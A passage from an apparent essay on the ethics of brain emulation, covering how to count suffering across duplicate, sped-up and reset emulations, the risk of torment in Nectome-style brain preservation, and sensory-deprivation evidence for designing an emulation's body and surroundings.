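If clock time is the right measure, the thousand instances in the first example suffer for a total of 1,000 days, which is under three years. Mogensen considers this view more plausible than it first appears but does not argue for it. He also takes seriously the idea that neither kind of duration matters in itself. The badness of a pain would instead depend on some deeper property, perhaps one that every run of the same computation shares. In that case, the fast and slow Simones would suffer equally. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists the choice between the two kinds of duration as an open question.

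If suffering is measured by the clock, a sadist who torments an emulation for a subjective century could reduce the harm by using faster processors, even though his victim would think, plead and despair through exactly the same steps. This is very hard to accept, and Mogensen admits that the intuition in favour of subjective time is hard to shake off. He shows that nobody has explained why *s* belongs in the formula, but not that it should be left out.

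### Running the same mind twice

Copies of a mind are easy to count when they do different things. Five hundred copies of a bookkeeper, each working on a different ledger, soon have different thoughts, and hardly anyone would count their headaches as one. Exact duplicates are harder to count because two machines that run the same deterministic program from the same saved state, with the same inputs, go through the same states. If the program emulates a person, the two emulated people have identical experiences from start to finish.

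The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Quantity of experience* (2006) that there are then two experiences, a thesis he calls Duplication. The opposite view, which he calls Unification, is that there is one experience with two physical bases.

Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so pain is no reason not to make it. Torturing a person would also do no harm if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed somewhere. Bostrom finds this far-fetched. He adds that the universe is quite likely infinite, in which case random processes will produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Under Unification, nobody could then cause any pain, because every possible pain would exist anyway.

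On a mailing list in 2008, a contributor called Bruno dismissed this as "wishful thinking". The complaint has some merit, because a view can make ethics pointless and still be true. Bostrom answers partly that the question gets its meaning from its consequences for ethics and evidence, so those consequences are fair grounds for choosing a view. He also has an argument that does not depend on ethics. In an infinite universe, some observers will measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation wrongly. If the true temperature is 2.7 kelvin, far more observers will read 2.7 than 3.1, which is why a reading of 2.7 is evidence. If each possible experience existed only once, misleading readings would be as common as accurate ones, and nobody could learn anything from a measurement.

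Unification also makes a person's experience depend on what happens in places that have no contact with her. Her brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first enters a state that no other brain has ever been in, and stop at 10:34.

### Whether a duplicate adds anything

The physicist Adrian Kent, in *Replication Ethics* (2019), is less sure that repetition counts in full. In his thought experiment, Alice and other 21-year-olds are dying, but technicians have time to scan their brains and continue their lives in sealed computers that nobody observes. They can give *N* different people one life each, or run exactly the same life of Alice *N* times. If each life has value *V*, both options are worth *NV*, and repeating Alice takes fewer resources because it needs only one scan.

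Kent considers two views that deny full value to repeated runs of the same life. According to "replication futility", rerunning Alice's life adds nothing. According to "replication inferiority", a repeat adds something, but less than a new person would. He finds it hard to escape the intuition that creating a billion identical Alices is less good than creating a billion different people. He also says that if someone promised him an extra year of emulated life, he would feel muted gratitude at best for exact repeats of that year. He does not claim to have settled the matter.

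The lives Kent considers are good ones, and most of his reasons do not apply to torment. A varied collection of good lives may be more interesting than a uniform one, but a lack of variety does not make torture less harmful. Kent also suggests that it is unjust to give Alice every life and the others none. Applied to torment, this concern makes repetition worse, because Alice suffers every time. The one reason that still applies is the idea that experience depends only on information processing, so identical runs amount to a single set of experiences. This is Unification, which faces Bostrom's objections.

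Near-duplicates make futility, the view that exact duplicates add nothing, even harder to accept for pain. Kent imagines a brief glitch that changes the shade of one pixel in one of two otherwise identical runs. It would be odd if this restored the second run's full value, so if exact duplicates add nothing, near-duplicates must add very little. An operator could then torment a thousand instances in slightly different ways and do hardly more harm than by tormenting one. Yet one person's toothache is presumably much like another's, and dentists don't treat it as less important for that reason. Someone would also have to decide how different two lives must be before they count separately. Kent strongly warns against applying such a measure to existing groups of people, since it could easily be used to dehumanize them.

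The physicist Markus Müller concludes in *Law without law* (2019) that running a "closed" simulation of torture, one that takes in no data from outside, causes no suffering. His theory starts with the states of observers and the probability of each observer's next state, and derives the external world from these. In this theory, observer states are abstract, so a computer can neither create nor destroy them. A closed simulation only displays what its program already implies mathematically, much as screening a war documentary shows soldiers being hurt without hurting them. Switching it off would not help the victim either. But if outside data enters, the operator's choices affect what the simulated person is likely to experience, and torture becomes a real "mind crime", Bostrom's term for harm done to conscious minds inside a computation.

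Müller's view bases a large moral exemption on a speculative theory of physics. It would excuse someone who wrote a complete program of torture, sealed the machine and left, but not a firm that gives its emulated bookkeepers new ledgers every morning or a sadist who adjusts the torment as he watches.

### A tormented mind and a backup

If an operator runs the same hour of torment on two machines, there are two hours of suffering on Bostrom's view, Duplication, and one under Unification. Someone who accepts futility could agree that there are two experiences but hold that only one matters. Futility therefore implies that cancelling the second run before it starts would spare nobody anything that matters. Replication inferiority would put the total between one hour and two. Duplication is much easier to believe here, because a person on the second machine would still be screaming, whatever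 had happened on the first.

Intuitions are weaker when nobody means to create a second mind, as when a company runs an emulation on two machines only to catch hardware errors. One of Bostrom's thought experiments bears on such backups, though he does not discuss them. He imagines a conscious mind running on a computer made of copper wires. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire and component, then pulls the halves apart, leaving two working computers. Bostrom says the doubling happens when the sheet is inserted, because current can then no longer get round a blockage in one half by crossing into the other, and each half would respond independently if it received different inputs.

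Some people resist this because the mind would notice nothing when the sheet went in. But Reducing Suffering points out that there is no law of conservation of consciousness like the one for mass and energy.

The number of minds therefore depends partly on how engineers check for errors. If they double each logic gate and merge the two outputs before the next gate, neither half can compute anything substantial on its own, and Bostrom would count one mind. If they run a complete second machine in step with the first, he would count two, even if the second machine's only purpose is to raise an alarm when the results differ. Machines that regularly correct each other are an intermediate case. On his account, fragments of a second stream of experience appear once a large enough part of the circuitry runs separately for long enough, whereas a saved file that nobody runs adds no experience.

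*N* might not be a whole number. Bostrom thinks that if the insulation leaks at random, there could be a fractional quantity of experience. The pain would feel exactly the same, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two do. Joe, Chalmers's half-silicon man, could then lose his headache gradually without ever being wrong about how it felt.

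### Suffering that a reset erases

A surgeon could give a patient a drug that stops her from forming memories but leaves her able to feel pain. She would scream through a two-hour operation, then wake up cheerful and ask when it will start. Nearly everyone would say that something terrible had happened to her, and no hospital could defend doing this to save money on anaesthetic.

Two of Mogensen's examples support that judgment. Someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes it lasted five is no better off for the mistake. One minute of pain with a false memory of five earlier minutes of pain is clearly not as bad as six minutes of real pain. It is hard to see how deleting a true memory could reduce the amount of suffering if a false memory cannot increase it.

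A reset erases more than the drug does. The patient's body went through the operation and may keep some trace of it, whereas the restarted emulation is exactly as it was before the pain. The patient who screamed also survives and wakes up, whereas the instance of the emulation that suffered stops, and a new one starts from a state saved earlier. One could describe this as the victim dying at the end of her torture while a twin who never felt it carries on. On that description the reset adds a harm, and it does not undo the pain on either description.

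It helps to distinguish harm felt at the time from harm to a continuing life. If an operator torments an emulation for an hour and then resets it, the hour counts in full as felt harm, but the continuing person escapes the trauma and loses only an hour. Erasing a happy subjective year causes no pain, but the person loses the friendships she formed and everything she learned in that time. An operator would be free to erase that year if only felt harm counted, or to torture someone every night and reset her afterwards if only harm to the continuing life counted.

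Repeated resets also raise the question of whether duplicate experiences add suffering. An emulation that restarts from the same state and receives the same inputs lives through the same hour again. Kent finds it hard to see why it should matter whether identical runs happen side by side or one after another, so someone who thinks duplicates add nothing should also think the thousandth repeat adds nothing. On Bostrom's view, a thousand repeats of a painful hour make 1,000 hours of pain. They may still be less bad than 1,000 continuous hours, because no instance goes through weeks of mounting despair.

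### Choosing the number, the speed and the resets

Suppose the thousand instances from the first example are exact duplicates, all in pain for the whole day. The amount of suffering then depends on which answers are right.

| | Every run counts | Exact duplicates count once |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective time | about 274 years | 100 days |
| Clock time | about 2.7 years | 1 day |

An operator who does not know which column is right can still calculate the expected number of streams of pain. If *q* is the probability that duplicates count separately, that number is 1 + q(N − 1) for *N* duplicates. With *q* at 10%, a thousand duplicates give about 101. An operator would need to be very confident in Unification or futility to treat the extra runs as harmless, and one worried about hardware faults can often avoid the issue by building the redundancy into the components.

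How speeding up an emulation affects its suffering depends on whether the operator has fixed the task or the time. If a procedure has a set number of steps, running it faster leaves the suffering unchanged when measured in subjective time and reduces it when measured in clock time, so the operator may as well run it fast. In an open-ended session, every increase in speed adds subjective time before anybody can step in. At 1,000 times human speed, checking on an emulation once per subjective hour means checking every 3.6 seconds. No human supervisor can do that, so the software would have to pause the emulation whenever a check was late.

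A reset can spare a person a traumatic memory, and she might reasonably ask for a reset for that reason. The operator should still count the suffering he caused before the reset, whether he meant the reset as a kindness or used it to overcome a refusal. He would have to record the erased hours outside the emulation, since it cannot report them after the reset.

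## Deciding whether to be preserved for uploading when torment is possible

An operator decides how fast an emulation runs, how many instances to start and when to reset them. The person whose brain it copies has to decide before she dies whether to leave a brain that anyone could scan.

In March 2026 Aurelia Song, the founder of the preservation company Nectome, described its service in *Less Dead*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. A reader complained in the comments that nobody had discussed the risk of extreme suffering. She asked whether she should prefer death, and make sure that nothing of her brain survives, if there is even a 2% chance that a hostile AI or an autocratic government will use the technology to make someone suffer for a billion years. Another reader agreed. He expected Nectome to fail and waste its customers' money, and thought that if it did succeed, a good revival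 was no more likely than a terrible one.

### Nectome's terms

Nectome plans to preserve only people who are dying, and only by appointment. Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher, described the procedure in *Nectome* (2026) after visiting the company. He wants Nectome to succeed and bought two of its discount cards, but he is frank about its weaknesses. The client travels to Oregon, where two doctors must each confirm that she has less than six months to live before she can obtain life-ending drugs. She spends a night or two with her family in a converted house, then mixes the drugs and drinks them. After a nurse practitioner pronounces her dead, the team connects tubes to the arteries at her heart, washes out the blood and fills her body with aldehydes, chemicals that lock proteins in place. They have to start within twelve minutes of death, because the brain's small blood vessels soon close.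 Nectome then intends to store the whole body at −32 °C.

The launch price is $250,000. Until the end of April 2026, people could pay $100,000 in advance or buy a $20,000 card whose discount grows until it covers the full price after ten years. When Song wrote her post, the company had practised on pigs and donated human bodies but had not yet preserved a client. Its staff put the chance of opening by July at 75% and by December at 90%. The evidence for the method is anatomical. Future Timeline (2026) reports that the company's latest pig study found intact membranes and traceable wiring, but that brain activity and memory did not return.

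Nectome interviews each client beforehand, partly to check that she understands the risks and can consent. It asks whether to cremate her if it is about to lose custody of her body, for instance after a change of government, or to try to keep her preserved no matter who takes control. It also asks which kinds of revival she will accept. She might rule out uploading, allow it only after a hundred years and only if nothing else is available, or insist that 1,000 people go first and like it. Waiting for the 1,000 would provide some evidence about how operators treat uploaded people, but their testimony could not settle whether they feel anything.

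The legal standing of these instructions is uncertain. Nectome's chief scientist, Borys Wróbel, says in a press article that clients would need to donate their brains and bodies for scientific research (reposted in Prisco, 2026, *Huge leap for brain preservation*). Song hopes that the law will one day treat a preserved person as someone in a long coma. Until it does, a client is leaving instructions about a donated body, and a court might not require a later owner to follow them.

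Nectome has faced questions about consent for years. In 2018, the MIT Media Lab ended a subcontract with the company after MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is 100 percent fatal* described its plans, according to Fortune's *MIT ends contract with Nectome, the 100% fatal brain freeze startup* (2018). Nectome then recruited Anders Sandberg to assemble an ethics board. The issues included informed consent and what happens if a government demands access to someone's preserved memories, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Controversial brain preservation company Nectome seeks second, more ethical, chance*. The Brain Preservation Foundation, which gave Song a prize for preserving a pig's brain, also wanted companies to publish an ethical and legal review of their contracts before serving the public, according to its *BPF Video Series Episode 1 of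 8*.

Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) reports a newer worry among ethicists that Nectome would tie assisted dying to a commercial service. A client has a reason to die while her brain is in good condition, perhaps weeks before she otherwise would. Nectome's preservations are also transferable, so a son can buy one for his mother. The interviewer then has to find out whether she wants it, but no interviewer can tell her how likely torment is.

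### Expected years of torment

Suppose a client has a 50% chance of waking to a good life and a 2% chance of waking to torment, and that otherwise nobody ever revives her. These figures, like the others in this calculation, are only illustrations. If staying dead counts as zero, preservation is a good bet for her when

p₁ × D₁ > w × p₂ × D₂

where *p₁* and *D₁* are the probability and length of the good life, *p₂* and *D₂* are the probability and length of the torment, and *w* is the number of good years it would take to make up for one year of torment.

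A 2% chance of the reader's billion years of torment gives 20 million expected years of torment. If the good life would last 10,000 years, a 50% chance of it gives only 5,000 expected years, and signing up looks like a terrible choice. But the result depends heavily on the assumed durations.

| Length of torment | Length of good life | Expected torment | Expected good life | Preservation wins if *w* is below |
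|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 10,000 years | 20 million years | 5,000 years | 1/4,000 |
| 100 years | 10,000 years | 2 years | 5,000 years | 2,500 |
| 1 billion years | 1 billion years | 20 million years | 500 million years | 25 |

If torment would last a billion years, as the reader assumes, and a good life would last 10,000, she should sign up only if she would accept a year of torment in exchange for about two pleasant hours. If the torment would end after a century, she could consider a year of it 2,000 times as bad as a year of good life is good and still sign up. If both would last a billion years, the expected good years outnumber the expected years of torment by 25 to 1, so she should sign up unless she considers a year of torment more than 25 times as bad as a good year is good.

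One way to choose *w* is to ask how many extra days of good life would make up for one day of the worst torture. Someone who answers "ten years" has a *w* of about 3,650 and should refuse preservation in all three cases, even the one where torment lasts only a century. Someone who answers "a week" has a *w* of 7 and should refuse only in the first case. Some people think no amount of happiness could make up for extreme torment, so for them any real chance of it is enough reason to refuse.

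A machine that can keep a mind in torment for a billion years could presumably keep one happy for as long, which is a reason to treat the two durations as equal. But the happy life could be much shorter, because a happy person might choose to end her life after 10,000 years, whereas a tormented one may be unable to die.

The second reader's pessimism about Nectome matters less to this comparison than it seems to. Harms guessed that the company had a 40% chance of falling apart over the next half-century, even if AI did not upend the world. Suppose instead there is a 90% chance that her brain never reaches anyone who can scan it. Both sides of the inequality then shrink to a tenth of their size, so the larger side is still larger. A small chance of revival is a good reason to keep the $250,000, but it does not make torment any less likely relative to a good life.

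### Cremation as a safeguard

Song answered the objection in a later post about long-term care. Writing for Nectome, she said she could not rule out a very unpleasant future, whether through a hostile AI or in some other way. If the company expected to lose control of the bodies, for example because they were to be confiscated under a new law, it would cremate the clients who had asked for that and might bury the others in permafrost at a secret location. In her experience, about half of people want cremation in that situation and the other half want to stay preserved no matter what. With these plans, she hopes her clients will face only the sudden disasters that could also strike living people.

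This safeguard should work best against slow threats, such as a bill that takes months to pass. A government that wanted the bodies might well forbid anyone to burn them, or seize them without warning. The people responsible for cremating the bodies would work for a separate non-profit, which Nectome had planned but not yet set up when Song made the offer. Cremation would not protect a client once somebody had scanned her brain, because an operator could run the scan without the body. She would then depend on whatever legal protection emulations had.

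Suppose the safeguard prevents three quarters of the torment. The 2% risk falls to 0.5%, and the reader's 20 million expected years of torment fall to 5 million, which is still a thousand times the expected years of good life. Even at a *w* of 1, the safeguard would have to fail no more than once in 4,000 times to bring the two level, and no company can promise that. If torment lasts only a century, the same safeguard raises the break-even *w* from 2,500 to 10,000, which is enough to change the mind of the woman who wanted ten good years for a day of torture. She would also have to allow for false alarms, in which Nectome cremates someone who would have had a good revival.

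### Who would torment an emulation

The reader's 2% covers tormentors with very different aims, which affect how long the torment would last. Researchers who study s-risks (risks of astronomical suffering) usually distinguish suffering that somebody wants to cause from suffering that is a by-product of something else. Sadists, punishers and extortionists want their victims to suffer, although extortionists want it only as a means. An indifferent operator doesn't mind causing suffering as a by-product.

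A sadist needs a stolen scan and a computer to torment an uploaded person. People who would do this are presumably rare, but one thief is enough, and he can copy the file for others. He has little reason to continue for a billion years, since he will eventually die or lose interest, but he might leave the program running.

Punishment is a better reason to make torment last. In Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail* (2010), civilisations record people's minds and put them in simulated hells. According to Physics Today's *Computing hell* (2013), some species in the novel defend the hells as an effective deterrent, others condemn them as a moral outrage, and the two sides agree to settle the matter by a vast simulated war. The defenders' reasoning favours long sentences, because people fear eternal torment more than ten years of it.

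Deterrence gives a future regime little reason to torment a Nectome client. She died before it made its laws, so its threats could not have influenced her, and hurting her would frighten the living only if they thought they might be treated the same way. A convincing fake hell would also deter people as well as a real one unless they could check. Retribution is a greater danger to her. A later society might decide that people of the 2020s deserve to suffer for something that was legal at the time, such as eating meat, and it could punish them for that reason even if nobody else knew.

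An extortionist could threaten to torment an emulation unless somebody pays. He needs a target who cares about the victim, such as her husband, or a charity that has promised to look after preserved people. Emulations therefore become more valuable as hostages the more openly a society cares about them. If targets reliably refuse, the threat gains him nothing, though he may carry it out once to make the next one credible. S-risk researchers are particularly worried about powerful AI systems threatening each other this way, because the hostages could number in the billions.

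Indifference is probably the most likely reason an operator would let an emulation suffer, because it requires no malice. An operator might want labour, as in "Lena", or a subject for experiments, and ignore the emulation's distress. But such an operator has no reason to keep paying to run a mind that is no longer useful, and other software may do the work better by the time anyone can upload a brain preserved in 2026. Many indifferent operators would therefore never start the emulation.

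Motives that could sustain a billion years of torment therefore seem much less likely than motives that would sustain a month of it. Assigning the whole 2% risk to a billion years exaggerates the danger, but the bet is still bad if the risk is split. Suppose there is a 1.99% chance of a century of torment and a 0.01% chance of a billion years. The century adds about 2 expected years of torment and the billion years add 100,000, which is still twenty times the 5,000 good years.

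### What torment would cost

One reply is that torment would make up only a small fraction of emulated life. Computers cost money, so most operators in a competitive economy would run emulations for profit, and tormenting them would earn nothing.

The cost of running an emulation gives less protection against torment if the hardware is more efficient. If the 14,000 graphics processors in Lu and colleagues' simulation each drew 300 watts, and electricity cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one subjective year at the simulation's best speed would cost about $240 million. An emulation that matched the biological brain's power use of about 20 watts would need about 175 kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost $17.50.

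At that price a sadist could buy a century of torment for $1,750. A billion years would cost $17.5 billion, which almost no individual could afford, but a large state or an AI that controlled an economy could. Cost is therefore a fairly good reason to doubt that a lone sadist would torment someone for a billion years, but a poor reason to doubt that he would do it for a hundred.

A client may also object that the share of emulated life spent in torment is the wrong measure, because she wants to know what will happen to her. Some people argue that a sadist is almost certain to get hold of her file if it lasts long enough. If the risk is a constant one in a million each year, the chance is about 0.1% over a thousand years and 63% over a million.

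This argument assumes that the yearly risk never falls. If it started at one in a million and halved every century, the total risk over all future time would be only about 0.02%. Computer security might improve that much, or it might get worse as more people made copies. Nobody can say yet. A client who wants to limit the danger might reasonably ask for her file to be deleted after a fixed time.

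### The risk to people who are still alive

Another reply is that the argument proves too much. Cancer treatment and malaria drugs also keep people alive into a future that might contain tormentors, and having children brings new people into it. An AI that wanted to upload people by force could presumably scan the living as well as the preserved. Hardly anyone thinks this risk is a reason to stop treating malaria.

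The reply works against someone who treats any possibility of torment as decisive, but it doesn't account for differences in exposure to that risk. A patient who recovers from cancer may gain ten years, during which she can follow what is happening in the world, vote, or move abroad. A preserved person might lie in a freezer for two hundred years, unable to do anything about what happens outside.

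She needs to estimate how much preservation adds to a risk she would run anyway. It may add little for a healthy thirty-year-old who expects to be alive when uploading arrives, but it adds nearly all of the risk for a terminally ill woman whose family would otherwise cremate her next month. The reply is therefore weakest for the people who have to decide, since Nectome accepts only the terminally ill.

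The first reader also asked whether one should prefer death. The argument does not support that for a healthy person. No one can upload a human being today, no evidence supports the 2% figure, and she can refuse preservation at the end of her life without shortening it.

Refusing preservation may also protect the person who refuses more than it reduces suffering overall. A tormentor cannot upload someone whose brain is gone, but unless he wants that particular person, he can use another scan or generate a simulated person who never had a brain. The case against preservation therefore rests mainly on self-interest, unless more preserved brains would lead to more torment overall.

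### Very small probabilities

Song advertises Nectome as a "non-Pascal's wager version of cryonics". Pascal's wager is the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God, and critics say people reason the same way when they pay to freeze a badly damaged brain in the hope of living for ever. Song means that her method preserves enough that customers are not relying on a tiny chance. Her claim is about whether the brain's information survives, so it does not address the reader's objection. That objection is a reversed Pascal's wager, in which people should give up a good chance of something valuable because of a small chance of something enormously bad.

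Many people think that tiny probabilities should not have this power, however large the harm, because otherwise anyone could control their decisions by describing a bad enough threat. But 2% is not tiny. Few people would board an aeroplane with a 2% chance of crashing, and 2% is above both the 1% and the one-in-a-thousand thresholds that Bradley and Saad mention.

But the reader only supposed the 2%, and the real probability could be far lower. If the torment lasts a billion years, the good life lasts 10,000, and *w* is 1, the objection succeeds at any probability above one in 200,000. If torment is a thousand times as bad as a good life is good, it succeeds above one in 200 million. Nobody knows enough about the politics or technology of the distant future to tell one in 200 million from one in 200 billion, yet the decision would depend on the difference. It seems reasonable to refuse to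 decide about preservation on that basis.

To be consistent, a person who ignores a one-in-a-million chance of torment should also refuse to pay for a one-in-a-million chance of revival. A commenter under Song's post could consistently ignore that risk and keep his existing freezing arrangements, because he gives them a 5% chance of working. Anyone who dismisses small risks also has to add up related ones first, since a thousand separate routes to torment, each with a probability of one in a million, come to about one in a thousand.

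### Refusing preservation and destroying the brain

There is little survey evidence on why people refuse preservation or uploading. Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife* describes a survey of more than 300 American physicians by the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues. The physicians' median estimate was a 25.5% chance that preservation under the right conditions could keep enough information for a future revival. This estimate concerns feasibility, not how many of them would want to be revived or what they would fear.

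Few people have chosen preservation. Harms puts the number at about 250 each for Alcor and the Cryonics Institute, the two largest organisations, over some fifty years. Price, disbelief and embarrassment would explain these small numbers as well as fear of torment would. Several readers told Song that $250,000 was too much. A member of her staff said that people seldom object to the assisted dying and are far more likely to mention overpopulation or wonder whether the future would want them. Song's impression that half of people would choose cremation over a loss of custody is the nearest thing to evidence about fear of torment, but it is based on people who were already talking to a preservation company.

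Someone who decides against preservation does not have to do anything unusual. Her brain will decay, and according to Nectome, a delay of more than twelve minutes spoils a high-quality preservation. Defenders of older freezing methods say that a damaged brain may still hold much information, so a very cautious person could ask for cremation soon after death. Her letters, diary and social media posts hold too little to rebuild her mind, so she need not worry much about them.

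A person may refuse preservation because expected torment outweighs the expected good life, but a stranger could use the same reasoning to conclude that he ought to break into Nectome's storage and destroy everyone in it for their own sake. Almost nobody would accept this, even among people who would refuse preservation themselves. The clients took a risk with their own futures, and a stranger who gives torment a higher *w* has no right to impose it on them. Likewise, relatives have no right to preserve a woman who asked for cremation, even if they cannot bear to lose her.

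Neither rule helps when the one at risk cannot express a wish. When Harms visited Nectome, the company was preparing to preserve someone's dog as its first commercial preservation.

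## Designing an emulation's body and surroundings, and watching for distress

If someone emulates a dog, the copied brain will still be set up to run, sniff and listen for its owner. The builder will have to supply legs, smells and an owner, or run the emulation without them. Anyone who emulates a person will face the same choice, and a bad decision could leave the emulated person with only a screen.

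A brain builds a model of the world from sensory input. According to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, an emulated brain would therefore need an emulated body in a simulated environment to work properly.

An emulation might feel pain even without a body, as some amputees feel pain in a missing limb. *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation* (Doane, 1955) cites a compilation of 1,576 amputations in which nearly 93% of cases involved a phantom limb, meaning that the patient still felt the missing arm or leg. Estimates of how many phantoms hurt went as high as 75%, though one was much lower. In a small study of 24 children, none who had lost a limb before the age of six developed a phantom, which suggests that a brain first has to learn what body it has. An accurate copy of an adult's brain would include this knowledge, so an emulation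 started without a body might feel a phantom of the whole body, and the phantom might hurt. The comparison is imperfect, because irritated nerves in the stump contribute to some phantom pain and an emulation would have no stump.

### People who lost sensation, company or movement

In 1951 Donald Hebb, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, got a grant from Canada's Defense Research Board to study how people behave in monotonous conditions, as Scientific American reported in January 1957. Time's *Twilight of the Brain* describes the experiment his colleague Woodburn Heron ran there. Heron paid students $20 a day to lie on a soft bed in a soundproofed cubicle. They wore translucent goggles that let through only a foggy glow, and cardboard gauntlets over thick gloves.

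The students slept at first, then grew restless and sang and talked to themselves. They were glad to be given mental arithmetic over an intercom, although their arithmetic fell to primary-school level. They began to see dots and lines, and later whole scenes, such as squirrels marching across snow with sacks on their backs. One student felt pellets from a tiny rocket ship hit his arm. Some students quit after a day and others lasted six, with short breaks for food. The visions stopped as soon as the students left the cubicle, but headaches and trouble studying could last another 24 hours.

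Anyone could leave, so the students who stayed longest were probably those who minded least. Expectation may also explain part of the effect. Orne and Scheibe (1964) pointed to earlier work on whether "indirect suggestion" produces the symptoms, and a student who has heard about the squirrels may be more likely to see some. Later experiments did not all agree. In *Perceptual Isolation and Schizophrenia*, Lawes sorted the published results into two groups, one of which showed marked disturbances of thinking, imagery and the sense of time.

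Samson (1966) noted that strong but patternless stimulation seemed to affect people more drastically than darkness and silence did, except in radical procedures such as immersion in water. The difference may arise because sense organs keep firing by themselves in the dark. An emulation copied from a brain alone has no eyes or ears to do that, so an input the builder leaves unconnected could produce a deeper silence than any student in this research experienced. Replacing the missing input with random noise might be even worse.

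Prisoners in solitary confinement keep their senses but lose company, and they cannot choose to leave. The United Nations' Nelson Mandela Rules, a set of minimum standards for prisons, define solitary confinement as 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact, and forbid it for more than 15 days in a row. An emulation running alone at 1,000 times human speed would pass the 15-day limit in under 22 minutes of real time. Evidence from prisons is hard to apply directly because fear, violence and earlier mental illness may cause some of the harm. In *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*, Myers, Murphy and colleagues (1966) studied people outside prison, combining social isolation with greatly reduced sensation, but only for four days.

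The evidence on much longer confinement comes from locked-in syndrome, in which a person is conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak, usually after damage to the brainstem. Patients communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. In *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) invited 168 members of a French patients' association to fill in a questionnaire with somebody's help. Respondents rated their well-being on a scale from −5, the worst period of their lives, to +5, the best period before the illness. The team could analyse replies from 65 people, of whom 47 (72%) rated their well-being at zero or above, which the team counted as happy. The median rating in this group was +3, and among the other 18 it was −4.

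That is a remarkable result for people who had been locked in for a median of eight years, but the 72% is probably too high. Of the 168 people invited, 77 never replied. Another 26 left out ratings that the analysis needed, and they tended to be in more pain. If all 26 were unhappy, the happy share of those who replied falls to 52%, and if everyone who never replied was unhappy too, the happy share of those invited is 28%. The helpers may also have influenced what patients said. Only about half of the happy group wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped.

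People with locked-in syndrome say they are happier than outsiders expect. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) reports that carers and relatives underrate patients' quality of life. In *A European survey on attitudes towards pain and end-of-life issues*, 56% of 3,332 people at conferences said they would not want to be kept alive with the syndrome. But 58% of the patients in the French survey did not want resuscitation, so outsiders and patients may disagree less about death than about how happy patients are. A builder should be wary of relying on imagination alone to judge what an emulation could bear, and should ask it.

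Locked-in patients seem to fare better with time. In the French survey, patients who had been locked in for longer were more likely to be happy, as were those who had recovered some speech and those without anxiety. For *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (2015), Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues questioned patients twice, six years apart. Nearly 75% of the 39 patients reported a stable or improved quality of life, according to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*. Bruno and colleagues recommend that doctors propose a waiting period to newly locked-in patients who ask to die, since their well-being may take a year to settle.

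They also suggest that time and happiness may be linked because unhappy patients die sooner, which would make the survivors look well adapted even if nobody's mood improved. Emulations that cannot die would never drop out of the sample, so an operator should not assume that an emulation that is miserable in its first year will be content in its eighth.

| | Senses | Movement | Company | Way out |
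|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGill students | blurred or muffled | restricted | an occasional voice | could quit |
| Prisoners in solitary | working, but little to sense | within a cell | little or none | none of their own |
| Locked-in patients | largely intact | eyes, sometimes more | often family and carers | can ask doctors to stop treatment |
| Emulation with only a text window | text | typing | whoever writes to it | whatever the operator allows |

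No human group matches the last row. Locked-in patients show that people can adapt to losing almost all movement, but these patients can still see, hear and live among other people, so we can't conclude from them that a person could adapt to a text window. The McGill students are closer to that case, and some of them wanted to leave after a day.

### What to build, and in what order

The body has to come first, because everything else reaches the emulation through it. A virtual body must send the brain the signals it expects and respond to the brain's commands to move. Small mistakes could be horrible. If a programmer enters the wrong value for the carbon dioxide in her virtual blood, an emulated woman might feel that she is suffocating however deeply she breathes. Most of the effort goes into working out what signals each nerve should carry. Eon's engineers largely avoided this with the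 fly by choosing the links between brain and body themselves. A robotic body would let the woman hug her daughter, but it would need maintenance and tie her to the speed of the physical world. The builder should also keep a virtual body ready so that she isn't left without one if the robot breaks.

Company is harder to supply than furniture, because friends and relatives have to give up their time and will eventually die, while the emulation may not. Copies of the emulation would be poor company at first, since they would all remember the same life and have nothing new to tell one another. Being able to talk easily may also matter more than having someone in the house. In the French survey, patients' happiness was associated with recovering some speech but not with living with a partner.

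Conversation also depends on speed. Sandberg has asked whether emulations should have "time-rate rights", including a right to run in real time so that they can deal with people outside. At 100 times human speed, a daughter who hesitates for ten seconds keeps her emulated mother waiting for nearly 17 minutes. At a sixty-fifth of human speed, a four-hour visit feels to the mother like less than four minutes. An operator who slows a fast emulation to real time gives up whatever it could have earned at the higher speed. The emulation also has to run without interruption, because if a busy server pauses the mother for an hour, she feels no gap but sees her daughter vanish mid-sentence.

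A faithful copy of a human brain would presumably get tired and need to sleep for about a third of its running time. An operator might pause the emulation at night to save money, but this would not replace sleep. No brain processes run during a pause, so the emulation would resume exactly as tired as before.

An emulation's surroundings would also need variety. Doane proposed that normal perception depends on continual sensory input of "varied pattern", so neither a blank wall nor random noise would be enough. Sandberg has warned that online virtual worlds like Second Life might be too boring for an emulation. Designing new places and events is expensive, so a builder may repeat old ones. If the same bus passes every ten minutes with the same passengers, a street that seems interesting on the first day could be as monotonous as a cubicle after a subjective year.

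Giving an emulated woman control over her surroundings takes fewer resources, and it can make up for mistakes in the rest of the design. If she can dim the lights, mute a noise or walk into another room, she does not have to wait for a programmer to notice that something is bothering her. Among the locked-in patients, those who were dissatisfied with their mobility and recreation tended to be less happy, though the survey cannot show which caused which. Control also makes the emulation less predictable for the operator, because she may switch off a task as well as a noise. Controls fail most easily when each change needs the operator's approval, because then they work only while someone is paying attention.

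### Virtual painkillers

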